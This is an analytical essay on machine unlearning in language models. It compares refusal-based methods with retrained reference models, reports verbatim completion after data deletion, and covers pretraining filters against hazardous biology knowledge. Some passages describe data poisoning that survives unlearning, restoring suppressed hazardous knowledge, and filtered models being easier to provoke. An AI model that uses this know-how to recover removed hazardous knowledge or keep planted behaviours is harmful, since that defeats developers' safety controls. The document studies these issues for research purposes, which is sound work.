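LUNAR is clearly the best method by Shen and colleagues' measures, scoring more than four times as well as retraining. But if retraining is the standard, no method can be better than it, and LUNAR's deviation score is the furthest from the retrained model's in the table. NPO's is the closest, and its refusal quality is also almost the same as the retrained model's. Comparing deviation scores is only a rough guide, since two models can get the same score for different reasons, but LUNAR also differs from the retrained model in its much higher refusal quality, which is hard to dismiss.

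If the retrained model answered all the retained questions perfectly, its score of 34.1 would mean an overlap of about 0.34 with the right answers on the forget set. A model can get some overlap by guessing, especially when the answers are short, and this worsens its deviation score.

Shen and colleagues say that an unlearned model should ideally be indistinguishable from one trained only on the retain set. They describe the retrained model they want to imitate as one that "explicitly and lively communicates its inability to respond", but their own retrained model guessed a date, which they labelled a hallucination.

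A better argument for going beyond retraining is that someone can put the forgotten information back into a prompt, and a retrained model will then use it as if it had never been deleted. A developer might reasonably want to prevent this, but doing so goes beyond removing training data.

### When "I don't know" is the right answer

The best argument for counting refusal as unlearning is that a good assistant should admit when it lacks a fact. A well-trained chat model may say that it has no information when asked about a poet who never existed. Shen and colleagues relied on this ability when they used questions about imaginary things as reference prompts. If Alice's records were the only source of information about her, a model retrained without them would know as little about her as about the imaginary poet. Training the original model to say "I don't know" might then bring it closer to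 the retrained model.

On this argument, TOFU and PISTOL may be unfair to refusal because of how they produce their retrained models. TOFU trains its retrained model on between 3,600 and 3,960 questions about the remaining authors, each paired with a definite answer, which could easily teach the model to guess in the expected style. Shen and colleagues observed that models are often much better at admitting ignorance before such fine-tuning than after it.

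A result from Zhang and colleagues also fits this explanation. On the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, NPO's forget quality improved as they raised the weight of the retain set from 0 to 2. They suspect that the retained examples helped the model keep its usual answer templates while it lost the facts. Matching TOFU's reference may therefore depend partly on always giving an answer. If a developer's normal training also taught the model to reply that it doesn't know, the reference would be different, and the same refusals might match it.

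The unlearned model would still have to refuse about as often as a retrained one. Suppose a retrained assistant admits ignorance on 70% of questions about an unknown author and guesses on the other 30%. A model that always refuses then misplaces 30% of the probability, compared with all of it if the retrained assistant never refused. The unlearned model should also treat Alice like any other stranger. If it refuses every question about her but guesses freely about an equally obscure Bob, people may be able to tell that somebody asked for her removal. *SoK* makes the related point that training on plausible wrong answers helps hide the traces of unlearning.

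The case for refusal is much weaker when the information also appears in data that the developer may keep, as with the three newspapers that carried the same story. A model retrained on the remaining data could still answer correctly, so answering "I don't know" would make the unlearned model less like the retrained one.

Even where a refusal would be appropriate, it is poor evidence that the model has lost the information. Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could know that the information is gone if the model always abstains. One way is to check whether the model still assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to wrong ones, as the truth ratio does.

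The abstention argument doesn't support counting general refusal training as unlearning. A model's refusal to explain how to build a bomb usually isn't a statement that it lacks the information, and leaving texts about explosives out of its training data wouldn't make it refuse such requests.

LUNAR shows how similar the two kinds of refusal can look to a user. Shen and colleagues also tested it on common facts from pretraining, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. With Llama2-7B, steering towards harmful requests worked about as well as steering towards imaginary subjects. In both cases, the model's answers had no overlap with the correct ones on the forget set and an overlap of at least 0.98 on the retain set. Shen and colleagues also chose the layer so that the replies would mention a lack of information rather than a danger in the question. A user could therefore get the same apology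 from either version, though one has learned to process a question about Shakespeare more like a dangerous request. The abstention argument can't cover that version, even if it might cover the one based on imaginary subjects.

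## Whether deleting data removes an ability, and the reverse

The choice of target matters because deleting data does not always remove the abilities a model gained from it. Deleting a dataset and removing what it taught are the same task for TOFU's invented authors, but they are different tasks for most real requests. A model can keep an ability after the data is deleted because it learned the same thing from other data. It can also stop giving certain answers while retaining what it learned from the underlying data.

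### Deleting the data without losing the ability

Bogen and colleagues take their Mickey Mouse example from CommonCanvas, a model that generates images from written prompts and was trained only on images with a Creative Commons licence. The training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but he appears in some of the personal photographs, such as those taken by visitors to Disney World. When given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produces an image that resembles him.

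CommonCanvas was trained without the unlicensed pictures, so by the strict definition it has nothing left to unlearn. A court might still judge its drawing substantially similar to the copyrighted character, and deleting the pictures would then not have helped a copyright owner who wanted the drawings to stop.

The example also undermines a legal defence. Copyright law excuses people who create the same thing independently, so a company accused of copying an artist's work could retrain its model without that work, show that the new model still produces a similar picture, and argue that the work didn't cause the output. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because copies or derivative works may remain in the training data and influence the new model too.

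Reciting a long passage word for word would seem to depend much more on having seen that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of the recorded passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch on the rest.

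The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers searched the original data for a random sample of these passages and found near-copies of every one. Many of the passages came from web templates. For example, one page on a genealogy site has questions about where the McSweeney family came from and what its crest looks like, and another has the same questions about the Ragsdales. A model trained without the McSweeney page can still learn to write it from the many similar pages that remain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which used the same design with a model of about a billion parameters, also found that much of the text the model could complete was boilerplate, especially software licences.

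Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues then tried broader deletions. Deleting only exact copies had removed about 0.05% of the training tokens. Deleting every stretch of text that shared ten tokens in a row with a recorded passage removed 1.6%. Lowering the threshold to five tokens in a row removed 31%, and the retrained model still completed about 1% of the passages. More of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, than after the narrower deletions.

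The experiment shows that exact copies are a poor guide to which data an ability depends on. It doesn't show that models can recite text without learning it from somewhere, because the researchers found no passage that a model seemed to have composed without similar text or an obvious pattern to follow. In a separate test, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues fine-tuned models on garbled copies of a social media post, with about half the tokens in each copy replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word, though a search for matching phrases would have found almost nothing to delete.

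Barez and colleagues go further and argue that a model may keep an ability even when the remaining data does not resemble the deleted data. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge combine. A model that has unlearned a set of security exploits still understands programming, and it might work out an exploit from basic concepts. A model meant to write code needs those concepts, so the developer can hardly delete them.

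On their account, removal gets harder as it becomes less clear which examples are responsible. The effect of particular training examples is the easiest thing to remove, followed by general knowledge spread over many documents. Knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder to remove, and so are abilities that combine several basic skills. Removing hazardous knowledge can also make a model less safe in other ways. Without knowledge of a type of security flaw, for example, it may write code that contains that flaw.

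Barez and colleagues give a plausible account of how models could rebuild a capability, but they ran no experiments of their own and don't measure how often this happens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data, and that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Some apparent cases of rebuilding may therefore be learning from text that nobody found.

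### Losing the answers but keeping the influence

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods on two models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. They checked whether a model that had unlearned a fact in one wording had also lost it in others. For example, if the model had unlearned the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", they asked who Prince William's father was. The methods consistently failed to generalise to other wordings. Models could still recall paraphrased answers, and the facts remained in their middle layers.

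On the narrow view, unlearning hasn't failed if the model can still name Prince William's father, because that fact appears in many other documents. The finding matters more for facts that appear only in the forget set, such as those in the TOFU questions that Wang, Jing and colleagues also used.

A model can also keep something more general than a fact. Yoon and colleagues use "derived capability" for an ability that plausibly comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond its examples, such as a reasoning skill, a writing style or a habit of using certain tools.

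In the main example, a developer trains a model on step-by-step mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. That company's terms forbid this use, and it later demands that the developer make the model unlearn the solutions. The developer could train the model to refuse every question in the dataset, but the model would still be better at mathematics because of the solutions, even though it would score zero on those questions.

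Suppose a model trained without the solutions can solve 42% of new mathematics problems, and training on the solutions raises this to 60%. If the model solves 59% after unlearning, it has kept 17 of the 18 percentage points it gained, regardless of how it answers the original questions. If it solves only 20%, unlearning has also removed ability that came from data the developer was allowed to use.

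The narrow view works better in this case than its rivals. Targeting the capability would remove too much, since nobody wants the model to forget mathematics, while targeting only its answers to those particular questions would remove too little. A reference model retrained without the data shows the right amount to remove, if the developer can afford to train one. Yoon and colleagues admit that the result may be uncomfortable, because the model has to get worse at something its users value.

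Data poisoning tests more directly whether the data's influence is gone, because an attacker plants the examples to change the model's behaviour, whether or not the model can recite them. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), whose work Yoon and colleagues summarise, used forget sets made up entirely of poisoned examples and measured whether the bad behaviour remained after unlearning. They tried several types of attack on several model architectures, and existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

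*MUBox* (2025) reports that how well unlearning worked on a small image classifier depended heavily on the type of data poisoning and its setting. In one test, the experimenters mislabeled 2,500 training images and then used each method to unlearn them. When they mislabeled 5,000, one method could no longer maintain the classifier's accuracy.

These conditions favour deleting data, since the experimenters knew exactly which examples were bad. Retraining without those examples should have removed the behaviour, so the failure comes from the methods that try to avoid retraining. In CommonCanvas, by contrast, even perfect retraining leaves the ability in place.

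### Filtering hazardous documents out of pretraining

A developer who distrusts unlearning methods can leave hazardous documents out of the training data. This is the most direct test of whether a model trained without those documents also lacks the ability, though it isn't unlearning, since the model never learns from them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 biology documents in the forget set of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Their strong filter deleted any training document that contained at least two of the terms. That removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A weaker filter sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept many of the harmless ones. Even with the classifier,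 filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

Each model was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered datasets repeated some of the remaining text to reach that total.

A model can get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used two edited versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has the model rate each possible answer separately, so that it can't compare them. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

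| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Key terms only, in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Key terms only, then with the classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Key terms and classifier, in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the strong filter reduced their accuracy to the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they still scored about ten points above that level. They may have learned tricks for answering such questions, or their remaining knowledge of biology may have helped them rule out bad options. The general scores barely fell, and the small gains with the weaker filters could be random variation.

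WMDP has no retrained reference model, and these models are the closest substitute. Their scores suggest that 25% may be the wrong goal for a developer who wants to imitate a model that never saw the data. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after training that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. It lowered the multiple-choice score further than filtering did, so it is better at suppressing answers but lowers the score too much if the goal is to match a model trained on the filtered data.

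When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the hazardous knowledge, models trained on filtered data resisted for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This is good evidence that most of the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, whereas the other models still contained it but no longer output it.

### What the filtered models could still do

The filtered models had lost facts but could still use facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so suppression blocked the use of supplied facts where deleting data had not.

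How much filtering matters depends on what the model can look up. A filtered model connected to a search engine could retrieve the missing facts, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could find them with the same search engine. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could benefit by training one filtered model for everybody and letting it consult a database of sensitive biology only when it is working for trusted researchers.

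O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately corrupted biology papers into the final stage of training, expecting the false information to further suppress the model's hazardous knowledge. Instead, this often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that text with a biological flavour helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a model can appear to regain hazardous knowledge without having learned any true facts.

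The results for behaviours are much less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other 2025 studies, Maini et al. and Li et al., that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data. After safety fine-tuning, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Both studies suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

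O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this applies to tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, because a model can show them without precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove their source. This hypothesis fits the available results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and adds that researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the resulting capabilities.

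Triantafillou and colleagues' reference is a model retrained without any examples of the behaviour. If removing toxic text from the training data can make toxic output easier to elicit, a developer's model could match this reference and still have the behaviour she wanted to remove.

### Is capability control the wrong job for unlearning?

Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is promising for removing data but is inherently limited in controlling capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents and a hazardous ability largely disappeared, which at first seems to contradict that conclusion.

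The disagreement is partly over what to call an ability. The WMDP questions mostly test recall of facts, which Barez and colleagues would call knowledge. They don't test whether a model can plan an experiment or combine facts from several fields, which are the abilities Barez and colleagues expect a model to rebuild. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say the benchmark doesn't measure dangerous biological capabilities directly.

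The filter also deleted far more than the sample of hazardous papers it started with, which most unlearning methods can't do. It used the papers' vocabulary to find related documents across the whole training set. Few people who request unlearning could supply a list for such a filter, and a developer with a finished model would have to pretrain it again to use one. Barez and colleagues were mainly criticising attempts to change a finished model, and the filtering results don't show that those attempts work.

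*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes earlier work in which researchers applied unlearning to a model and then trained a new one from scratch to imitate it. The new model could match one trained only on harmless data. Because it learned from the old model's outputs, it presumably never received whatever knowledge remained in the old weights. If so, this method would come close to removing the knowledge rather than suppressing it. But it still requires training a new model, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments went no further than 500 million parameters.

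The filtering results show that Barez and colleagues are too pessimistic about specialised knowledge, at least when a developer filters the data before training and is willing to lose some harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* explores reducing that loss by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

Their argument about recombination is harder to settle because it should apply most to models that reason well. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered version could answer half of the standard WMDP biology questions. A model that weak might fail to rebuild the missing knowledge because it can't reason well enough, and a more capable model with the same gaps in its training data might succeed.
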